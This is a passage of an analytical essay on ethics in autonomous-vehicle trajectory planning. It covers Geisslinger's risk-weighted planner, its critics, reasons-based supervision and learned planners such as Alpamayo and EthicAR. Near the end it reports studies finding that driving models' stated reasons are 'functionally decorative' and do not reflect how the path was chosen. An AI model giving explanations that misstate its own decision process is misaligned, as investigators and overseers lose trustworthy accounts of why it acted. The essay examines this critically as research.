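If any trajectory is valid, the planner weighs risk against discomfort and lost time, so a faster journey can make up for a little extra risk. If none is valid, it considers risk alone. The risk limit, R_max, therefore takes priority over comfort and time. For example, it can keep the car behind a cyclist when overtaking would be too dangerous, however much time it would save. The researchers don't give R_max a number, but they note that speed limits already imply that society accepts some risk in exchange for mobility.

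Geisslinger argues that no single term is enough, and gives three cases in which following one term alone leads to a choice that many people would reject:

| Case | Option A | Option B | Total risk | Equality | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% chance of harm 1.0 to one person, none to the other | 50% chance of harm 0.6 to each | A | B | B |
| 2 | certain harm of 1.0 to both | 10% chance of harm 0.1 to one person, none to the other | B | A | B |
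| 3 | certain harm of 0.6 to one and 0.5 to the other | 50% chance of harm 1.0 to each | B | B | A |

He expects many people to choose B every time. A planner that adds the terms with equal weights chooses B in the first two cases but A in the third. In the third case, the worst-off term outweighs the others because it ignores probability, so the planner chooses two certain injuries over a 50% chance of worse ones.

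The responsibility term gives less weight to the risk faced by people who helped create the danger. Its factor r is 0 for someone with no responsibility and is always below 1. The planner works out the area that each road user could reach while obeying traffic law. A cyclist who could be hit only outside that area must have broken a rule, so her risk counts for less. Motorised road users always carry a small responsibility because their mass and speed create more danger. The term also assigns responsibility to road users who have more room to avoid a crash, such as a driver following another vehicle.

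Subtracting costs is dangerous because the planner might lower its total cost by putting a careless person at greater risk. The formula in the 2022 paper allows this, although Geisslinger and colleagues say their weighting prevents it. If one of five road users has a responsibility of 0.5, J_B adds a fifth of her risk to the cost and J_R subtracts half of her risk, so the sum of these two terms falls as her risk rises. In his dissertation, Geisslinger describes the danger of punishing people in this way and solves the problem by dividing J_R by the number of road users.

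No trajectory is valid in the failed-brakes case, so the planner would compare the options by risk alone. If it can also estimate the harm of hitting a barrier, and each death counts as a harm of 1, going straight on has an average risk of 0.5, against 0.25 for either swerve. Its risks are also less equal. The worst-off term is 1 for every option. The two swerves therefore tie, and both beat going straight on, whatever the weights given to average risk and inequality. If the small responsibility of motorised road users also applies to the car's own passenger, her risk counts for slightly less, and the car steers into the barrier.

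### The test in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner, which gave all its principles equal weight, with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a "standard" planner that didn't consider risk. They tested all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for testing planners. The scenarios covered cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recorded traffic, and others were made by hand to be dangerous.

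Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest values for each group of road users. The selfish and ethical planners, which both considered risk, reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The car's own risk was about the same under both, but the ethical planner significantly lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. They still faced the highest risks because a collision hurts them more.

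In the simulated crashes, the total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. To explain this, the researchers point to the small number of accidents and to inaccuracies in the risk model. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence that the ethical planner redistributes estimated risk than that it prevents injuries. Because the other road users followed fixed movements and never reacted to the car, the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test, although it is the principle most open to abuse.

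### Who sets the weights?

Suppose a car can pass a cyclist on one of two paths:

| Path | Risk to the cyclist | Risk to the passenger | Total | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.006 |

Path A has the lower total risk. Path B is better for the worst-off person, if that means the person at the highest risk. If the score is a weighted sum of the total and the highest risk, with weights a and b, path A wins when:

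0.011a + 0.010b < 0.012a + 0.006b, which means a > 4b

The planner therefore chooses path A only if total risk has more than four times the weight of protecting the worst-off. The physics of the situation and the two principles do not determine whether total risk should have that much weight.

The threshold also depends on how total risk is scaled. Geisslinger and colleagues divide it by the number of road users, so that the term has the same range however many people are present. With two road users, this doubles the threshold from four to eight. Adding eight people whom neither path endangers raises it to 40. A planner with a weight of 20 would therefore choose path A with two road users present and path B with ten.

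Their actual worst-off term uses the greatest harm instead of the highest risk. If a crash would be equally severe on both paths, that term is the same for both and doesn't protect the cyclist. The equality term would favour path B, but like Chauvier and Dogan's egalitarian rule, it can also favour a greater danger shared equally. A path C that put both people at a risk of 0.010 would be worse than path A for the passenger and no better for the cyclist. But with the equal weights used in the simulations, the total risk and equality terms add up to 0.0145 on path A and 0.010 on path C, so the planner would choose path C. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. It applies here whenever equality has more than half the weight of total risk.

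Geisslinger and colleagues do not set the weights. They want a social consensus among all road users to determine them, but they also call user choice an important requirement. These aims conflict because a collision usually hurts a cyclist more than someone in a car, so a planner that equalises risk will tend to move some of it onto the passenger. Buyers who could choose the weights would have a reason to give equality less weight, and the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that many would.

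For his dissertation, Geisslinger designed an online survey to find the weights. Participants choose nine times between two distributions of risk, and each choice narrows the range of weights they could hold. Choosing path B in the example above would show that a participant gives total risk at most four times the weight of the worst-off. Following Rawls, Geisslinger asks participants about situations in which they have no personal stake. He aimed for about 200 participants. Because anyone could take part, he also collected their age, gender and nationality to see how far they differed from the population.

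### The critics

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) is a two-page comment in the same journal. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) describes the debate over the planner as centring on two objections: that it takes some ethical principles out of context, and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

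The first objection might apply, for example, to the use of Rawls's principle. Rawls proposed protecting the worst-off as a standard for a society's basic institutions, which affect people's whole lives. The planner applies it to the next two seconds, and treats as "worst-off" whoever would be hurt most in a crash that may be very unlikely. One could defend this as a sensible rule for driving, but Rawls's arguments don't support it.

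Geisslinger's own three cases confirm that the principles conflict. This isn't a fault in itself, since only one principle would be needed if they always agreed. But a weighted sum settles every conflict without justifying the outcome, so the outcome is only as good as the argument for the weights. The researchers don't seem to have published a separate reply. In the dissertation, Geisslinger treats the conflicts as a reason to combine principles, but a critic who objects to the combination is unlikely to accept that.

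The critics don't think that experts should settle the matter among themselves. According to Hölzer's (2025) review in *Enter Technico*, the message of a book by Paulo and Kirchmair is that the public has to decide whom self-driving cars should save. But a public preference for equality may not be enough to determine how a planner should divide risk. Norbert Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that many people prefer to treat potential victims equally when a survey gives them that option, but that equal treatment can mean different things. In a trajectory planner, it could mean that everyone faces the same risk, as J_E requires, or that a unit of risk counts the same whoever bears it, as J_B already ensures. These two meanings favour different paths in the example.

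### Whose estimate of the risk?

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that Geisslinger's planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a slower vehicle through the other driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead. The car's sensors show enough room, so the manoeuvre seems safe, but the other driver hasn't seen the car coming and may feel in serious danger.

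The Munich planner has been criticized for ignoring two reasons why risk can differ between two road users: one would be hurt more in a collision, or one knows less about what the other will do. The criticism is right only about the second. The planner's harm formula gives a pedestrian and a car different values for the same crash, but both get the same collision probability, which depends on the car's predictions and ignores what the pedestrian can see.

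Their own planner estimates two risks for each other road user: the risk that person poses to the car, and the risk the car poses to that person, given how well he or she can predict its movements. It can then minimise one of three costs:

- The egoistic cost is the average of the risks to the car.
- The altruistic cost is the average of the risks to the others.
- The collective cost is (egoistic cost + altruistic cost) / 2.

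The planner can give less weight to risks further in the future. It also penalizes straying from the planned route and speed, which prevents it from reducing risk simply by stopping.

The researchers used 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 recorded on an American highway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other two, assuming in turn that other road users found the car easy, moderately hard or hard to predict. The collective car's own risk was between 7.5% and 8.7% higher than the egoistic car's, and the risk to each other road user was between 8.4% and 22.3% lower.

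The altruistic car had the worst overall result, because it put itself in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective car did. In one T-junction example, the egoistic car turned left ahead of approaching traffic, while the other two stopped to let a vehicle pass. The collective car wasn't always this cautious. In a merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap if other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise slowed down and joined behind them.

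Some of this improvement may exist only in the estimates. The other vehicles in the simulation kept to their paths whatever the car did, so what their drivers could see did not affect whether anyone crashed. The researchers also set the levels of unpredictability by hand, because models of how other people perceive a self-driving car are still at an early stage. The results show that the viewpoint changes how the car drives, but whether this prevents injuries depends on how real drivers react when a car surprises them.

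The collective cost is also still a total, with no separate term for equality or the worst-off. In the cyclist example, using it would change the risks being compared. Suppose path B approaches the cyclist from behind, where she can't see the car, and her risk from her own point of view is 0.011 instead of 0.006. Path B then has a total risk of 0.017 and a highest risk of 0.011, so path A is better on both measures and the weights no longer affect the choice.

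### Reasons instead of risks

A self-driving car can take fear and delay into account without counting them as risks. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary planner and adds a supervisor that checks the car's behaviour against the reasons of the people affected. The idea comes from work on meaningful human control, which holds that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the relevant people. If the car's behaviour fits somebody's reasons too poorly, the supervisor makes the planner find a new path.

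The test case is again a slow cyclist on a narrow road, where the car has to enter the opposite lane to overtake. Each person's reasons get a score between 0 and 1:

| Person | Score is 1 as long as | Score falls with |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | the car keeps to its side of the centre line | each metre over the line |
| Cyclist | the car stays more than 8 metres away | each metre closer, and each second beyond 5 that the car spends within 8 metres |
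| Driver | the car has spent less than 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist, or is further back | each extra second |

Beyond each limit, the score is e^(−0.2 × excess), with the excess in metres or seconds. The cyclist's score is one such value for safety multiplied by another for comfort. As printed, the safety formula gives a higher score as the car gets closer, but the text makes clear that the score should fall. If any person's score drops below 0.7, the planner has to look for another path. It can then temporarily lower the penalty for entering the forbidden lane.

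In the simulation, a car without the supervisor followed the cyclist to the end, repeatedly slowing down and speeding up, and took 35 seconds. With the supervisor, the driver's score fell below the threshold after 11.5 seconds, and the car overtook the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds. The scores for the cyclist and the policymaker dropped during the manoeuvre and recovered afterwards.

This shows that the trigger works in one scenario. The scores make it easy to explain why the car changed its plan, but they don't show that overtaking was right. D'Amato and colleagues' principles would have kept the car behind a cyclist who was merely slow, but here the car set the law aside after less than 12 seconds. The researchers acknowledge that the trigger doesn't resolve conflicts between values, and that the threshold doesn't capture judgements such as whether it is safe to pass when there is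 oncoming traffic.

The formulas also have undesirable consequences. To give a cyclist a score of at least 0.7, the car must stay more than about 6.2 metres away from her, which is impossible when overtaking on a narrow road. But a car that follows 13 metres behind her for the whole journey scores 1 for everybody, because the driver's waiting time counts only within 12 metres. The passenger is just as late as if the car had followed more closely.

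### Equal risks and different acts

In the slip road case, a heavy man's body would stop the car before it reached the two people on the crossing. We can compare this with steering to the verge, assuming both options carry the same risks: 0.6 for the person the car hits, 0.1 for the passenger and 0 for everyone else.

Total risk, equality and the worst-off term depend only on these numbers and the harms behind them, so if the harms are also the same, all three terms are the same for both options. The responsibility term is the same too, since neither the man nor the person on the verge has broken a rule. The planner therefore gives both options the same score, although in one of them the car uses a person as a brake. The collective cost has the same limitation. None of these scores depends on whether the car creates a danger by steering towards somebody or leaves a danger in place by holding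 its course.

A planner could look for such cases by removing one person from the predicted scene and recalculating everyone else's risk, a means test like Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's. The risk to the two people on the crossing would rise sharply without the man on the slip road, but stay at 0 without the person on the verge. With 1,000 candidate trajectories and five other road users, this would take 5,000 extra calculations, far fewer than trying every combination of actions in a long plan.

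The Munich planner couldn't currently run this check, because it scores each trajectory as if the car will complete it. It doesn't predict that hitting the man would stop the car, so it would count the two people on the crossing as endangered even with him in the way. It would probably reject the slip road because of that predicted danger, not because the route uses the man to stop the car. Engineers would first have to add a prediction of how each collision changes the car's movement.

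They would also have to decide where to put the result of the check. If it were another term in the cost function, the car could use a person whenever doing so reduced other risks by enough. Making it one of the validity levels would be closer to the principle of double effect, because the planner would then consider a trajectory that uses somebody only when it had no other.

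## Planners learned from data

Engineers chose the terms in the Munich planner's cost function, so someone who objects to how the planner treats cyclists can find the term responsible and change it. A planner learned from data has no such terms. It uses a neural network that takes in information about the street and returns a trajectory, and training sets the many numbers inside the network. An end-to-end driving model uses this approach for the whole task, from camera images to trajectory.

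In the failed-brakes case, the network would take in images of the street and a record of the car's recent motion, and output a series of positions, perhaps curving towards the verge. It may well respond to the person standing there, but it has no variable for her, no action called "steer to the verge" and no stated goal. The moral value function u therefore has nothing to assign values to, and a program testing for harm has no action to leave out and no effect to delete.

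NVIDIA introduced one system of this kind, Alpamayo, in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). It is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and produces movements. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes its two parts. A vision-language model takes images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, and generates a "chain of causation", a short text that links a driving decision to its causes. A second network, the action expert, then turns random noise into a trajectory.

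*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) distinguishes systems with separate parts for perception, prediction and planning from networks that go straight from vision to action. Some vision-language-action models only guide a separate driving policy, while others generate text and the car's path together. A separate policy gives engineers an obvious place to put a moral check. But according to *Designing value aligned autonomous vehicles from moral dilemmas to conflict sensitive design* (AIhub, 2025), today's systems typically optimise for safety and efficiency and don't explicitly consider conflicts between values, such as whether to damage the car or injure a dog.

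### Why dilemmas are hard to learn

A network can learn to drive by imitating recorded driving. To train Alpamayo's action expert, a program mixes a reference action a with random noise ε:

z = (1 − t) × ε + t × a

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the reference action. The network learns to output a − ε, the direction from the noise to the action. Once trained, it can turn fresh noise into a path like those in its training data.

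Suppose the data included 100 drivers whose brakes had failed on the street in our example, and half swerved onto the verge and half into the barrier. A simpler network that minimised its average error might return the path in between, which leads straight into the two people on the crossing. A network trained like Alpamayo's could learn both swerves, but the random noise it started from would determine whether the person on the verge or the passenger died. The drivers' swerves would also be a poor guide, because most drivers would have reacted before deciding anything, and a recorded path doesn't show whether the driver had seen the person on the verge.

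Recordings of real driving would contain almost no such cases. At the supposed rate of one trolley case in 12 billion miles, a company with 100 million miles of recordings would have less than a 1% chance of having even one. Engineers can invent dilemmas in a simulator, but Roff pointed out that they then have to specify the right answers.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people typically compare pairs of outputs and a program learns a reward from their choices. The planner would then learn from people's judgements instead of their reflexes. Keeling's objection to using surveys would still apply, because a majority can prefer an immoral rule.

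### Training a car to lower risk

A car can learn by trial and error without copying other drivers. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) presents EthicAR, a driving agent that learns in a simulator from a reward for driving well and a separate cost for endangering people. EthicAR uses safe reinforcement learning, which looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit.

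EthicAR has a decision level and an execution level, and only the decision level learns. At the decision level, a neural network chooses a sideways position, a speed and a time of up to two seconds in which to reach them. At the execution level, ordinary formulas turn these targets into a smooth curve, and two controllers steer the car along it and regulate its speed.

Li and Okhrin assume that other software has already located everyone accurately, so EthicAR isn't an end-to-end model. The network receives the car's own position and motion, two points on the route ahead, the eight nearest vehicles and at most four pedestrians or cyclists. It also has a memory of earlier moments, which helps it predict how other vehicles will move.

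The reward is higher when the car keeps to the desired speed, makes progress and drives smoothly. It adds 25 points for reaching the destination. It subtracts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same penalty as for leaving the road, even into an empty field.

The ethical cost has to correct this. It takes its formulas for harm, average risk, equality and the worst-off from Geisslinger and colleagues and gives the last three equal weight, but omits their responsibility term. Li and Okhrin calculate the probability of a collision differently, in two stages:

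1. A program checks whether the car's outline would overlap the other road user's if both followed their expected paths. If not, the probability is 0.
2. If the outlines overlap, the probability is e^(−D²/2), where D is the distance between the two, measured relative to the uncertainty of the prediction.

A direct hit has D = 0 and a probability of 1, while D = 2 gives about 0.14. Skipping the second stage saves computing time, but it means that if the car's expected path misses a cyclist by ten centimetres, the outlines don't overlap and the calculated risk is 0, however likely she is to wobble. For pedestrians and cyclists, Li and Okhrin use the paths that people actually took, with some noise added, and leave prediction to future work.

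During training, the program looks for a policy π that maximises:

reward(π) − λ × (cost(π) − limit)

The multiplier λ rises while the car exceeds its cost limit and falls when the car is within it. So the engineer sets the limit, and the program finds how heavily to weigh ethical cost against reward to enforce it. Like the tolerance in Svegliato and colleagues' duties framework, the limit provides no incentive to reduce danger further once the car complies.

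In almost every moment of training the ethical cost was close to zero, so the network had little to learn from. Reinforcement learning programs store past experiences and train on samples of them. Li and Okhrin made the program choose some experiences more often, according to this priority:

priority = w_r × (error in predicting reward) + w_c × (error in predicting ethical cost)

The weights depend on which error is larger, and the ethical cost can receive up to five-sixths of the total weight. If one near miss among 1,000 experiences had a priority of 50 and the others had a priority of 1, sampling in proportion to priority would pick the near miss about 5% of the time instead of 0.1%. The priority depends on how badly the network predicted an event, so a danger it already predicts well isn't sampled more often. Replay can't supply a dilemma that never occurred in the simulator.

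The simulated traffic came from the Waymo Open Dataset, recordings of real streets in six American cities. Li and Okhrin tested the trained cars on 75 scenarios that they had kept out of training. The "selfish" car's cost counted only risks to itself, and the "standard" car had no ethical cost at all. With the strictest limit, 0.6, the average risks were:

| Car | Risk to the car itself | Risk to others |
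|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Ethical, without prioritised replay | 0.049 | 0.165 |

Compared with the standard car, the ethical car reduced the risk to others by 82% and its own risk by 65%. Without prioritised replay, the risk to others more than doubled, so repeating rare events seems to matter. The ethical car's advantage over the selfish car is less certain, because the risk to others had a spread of about 0.07 around each average. As the limit became stricter, the risk to others fell steadily for the ethical car, from 0.099 to 0.088 to 0.071, but for the selfish car it rose from 0.119 to 0.157 before falling to 0.099. Li and Okhrin write that a stricter limit reduced this risk in both modes.

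Li and Okhrin don't report separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles. The average risk to "others" could fall even if cyclists faced more danger, as long as the risk to people in other vehicles fell enough. The ethical cost treats all road users equally, although Li and Okhrin note that engineers could give pedestrians and cyclists extra weight. The evaluation also used the same risk formula as the training, so it mainly shows that the car learned to reduce risk as that formula measures it.

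A separate measure, the time left before a collision if everyone kept their course and speed, supports this result. The ethical car had the fewest moments with both less than two seconds left and a high risk to others. Li and Okhrin also examined four ordinary conflicts. When a vehicle turned onto the main road ahead, the standard car and the version without prioritised replay both hit it, while the full version gave way despite having priority. When stuck behind a cyclist with dense traffic in the opposite lane, the full version waited, while the other cars they compared tried to overtake.

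None of the four conflicts is a driving dilemma in the sense used here, since each had an option that hurt nobody. In the failed-brakes case, the reward hardly distinguishes the options. Going straight hits pedestrians and loses 15 points, and both swerves also lose 15 if they count as leaving the road. The ethical cost favours the barrier because it wrongly leaves out the passenger's death. It includes only risks between road users, and a barrier isn't one.

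Li and Okhrin revised the paper twice in 2025. The November version has a new title, *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, which drops the earlier reference to moral reasoning. According to its abstract, the new policy was evaluated on two interactive benchmarks with five random seeds (different random starting points for training). It had 25% to 45% fewer conflicts than other policies that were equally successful at the driving task, and stayed within 5% of them on comfort. These percentages are for conflicts rather than risk, so they can't be compared with the earlier 82%. The new title is more accurate, because EthicAR learns to keep a risk score low and doesn't reason about duties or harm.

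Training can also impose a ranking of values. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026) includes an example in which an autonomous vehicle learns to act on safety, comfort and achievement (completing its own task). Its behaviour depends on how the engineer orders the three. Ranking the values avoids having to choose weights like those in EthicAR. But a correct incentive doesn't guarantee that a trained network will behave correctly in situations unlike those in its training.

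### Whether a stated reason affects the path

Unlike other learned planners, a driving model that generates reasons for its actions seems to allow those reasons to be checked against a moral principle. If Alpamayo generated "steer to the verge because fewer people are there", for example, a program or a person could check that sentence. The check would be useful only if the sentence helped to determine the path.

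Alpamayo's structure leaves this open because the action expert has access to the stated reason and to everything else the vision-language model has processed, including the images and the car's recent motion. It could therefore produce a good path without using the reason. The training objectives described in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* compare the generated reason with a reference text and the generated action with a reference action, but neither compares the reason with the action. One aim of NVIDIA's multi-stage training is to make the model's outputs consistent with each other.

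Suppose a car brakes and gives the reason that a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb. Researchers can investigate the connection in several ways:

- They can replace the reason with a different one and leave the images alone. If the reason caused the braking, the path should change.
- They can delete the reason. If the path stays the same, the car didn't need it.
- They can remove the pedestrian from the images and run the whole model again. Both the reason and the path should change.

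*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* aims to measure how changing the meaning of the reasoning affects the trajectory, and what happens when an object mentioned in the reasoning disappears from view. Removing a pedestrian, for example, can't by itself show that the reasoning caused the car to brake, because the image of the pedestrian may have produced the reasoning and the braking separately.

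In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), researchers replaced a driving model's reasons with ones for emergency braking, turning and aggressive acceleration in the same scene. The trajectories were nearly identical whenever the model had either the images or the car's recent motion. Deleting the reasons also left the trajectories nearly unchanged in both driving models tested. The paper calls the reasoning "functionally decorative", concluding that it accompanies the choice of path instead of leading to it.

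A planner may be right to ignore inserted reasons. A car with a clear view of a pedestrian should ignore a sentence telling it to accelerate, and a car that obeyed every such sentence would be dangerous. But this can't explain why deleting the car's own reasons made so little difference. The findings also count against questioning such a model about dilemmas to predict its driving. If an engineer tells it in words that its brakes have failed, it receives those words the same way it receives the stated reasons, so its answer would be weak evidence of where the car would steer.

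A driving model's stated reason may improve its driving without explaining its decision. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. In human evaluations of a leading driving model, they found that better reasoning didn't consistently go with better trajectories. They then trained a planner to be more faithful. It scored 4% higher on faithfulness than the best existing method of aligning reasons with actions, and 18% higher than training aimed only at trajectory errors, while driving about as well. Training can therefore strengthen the connection between reasons and actions, though the gain over the best existing method was small. After a crash, investigators would still need other evidence that the car's stated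 reason had affected what it did.

### Adding an explicit test

Engineers could leave the network as it is and put a moral test between its output and the steering. The simplest design filters complete trajectories. The network proposes several, another program predicts what each would do to the people nearby, and the test rejects some of them. A model like Alpamayo could supply the proposals by starting from different noise each time. What else the filter needs depends on the principle:

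| Test | What it needs besides the proposed trajectory |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | the predicted outcome of every other option |
| Do-no-harm | the predicted outcome of a default, such as holding the present course |
| Harm used as a means | a second prediction with the possible victim removed |

The utilitarian test can only assess the options the network proposes. If the network has learned from drivers who brake in a straight line, 20 proposals might all go straight on in the failed-brakes case, and the filter would never consider the barrier. Engineers could add candidates generated by formula, as the Munich planner does. They would also need to predict what happens after the first impact and specify what the car does if the filter rejects every candidate.

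The do-no-harm test can compare a complete trajectory only with the default, as it does a coarse manoeuvre such as "evade". To test the trajectory's parts, a program would have to extract a short list of manoeuvres from it, such as "change lane, then brake", and apply Lindner and colleagues' tests to that list. This requires a definition of each manoeuvre, and the definitions affect the verdict. If the car drifts a metre to the left, one program might record a lane change, which the test can leave out, and another might record nothing. After leaving out a manoeuvre, the program must also turn the remaining plan back into a path to predict its result. It should take the manoeuvres from the trajectory and not from the stated reason, because the reason may not match what the car does.

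EthicAR's two levels would make part of this easier. To test the plan without the lane change, a program could set the sideways target to the car's current position, keep the target speed and let the execution level calculate the new path. But each set of targets covers at most two seconds, so the program would need to predict the network's next few decisions to evaluate a longer plan.

A means test that removes the possible victim may work even on a learned planner, without a list of facts. In the slip road case, an engineer could remove the heavy man from the images and run the network again. If the car steers to the slip road only when he is there, his presence helps cause the choice. A car that steers to the verge to avoid the two people on the crossing should still do so when the verge is empty. The engineer would have to interpret the result with care, since an edited image might change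 the path merely because it is unfamiliar to the network. The engineer would also have to check that the network responds sensibly to the slip road at all, which is doubtful if nothing like it appeared in training.
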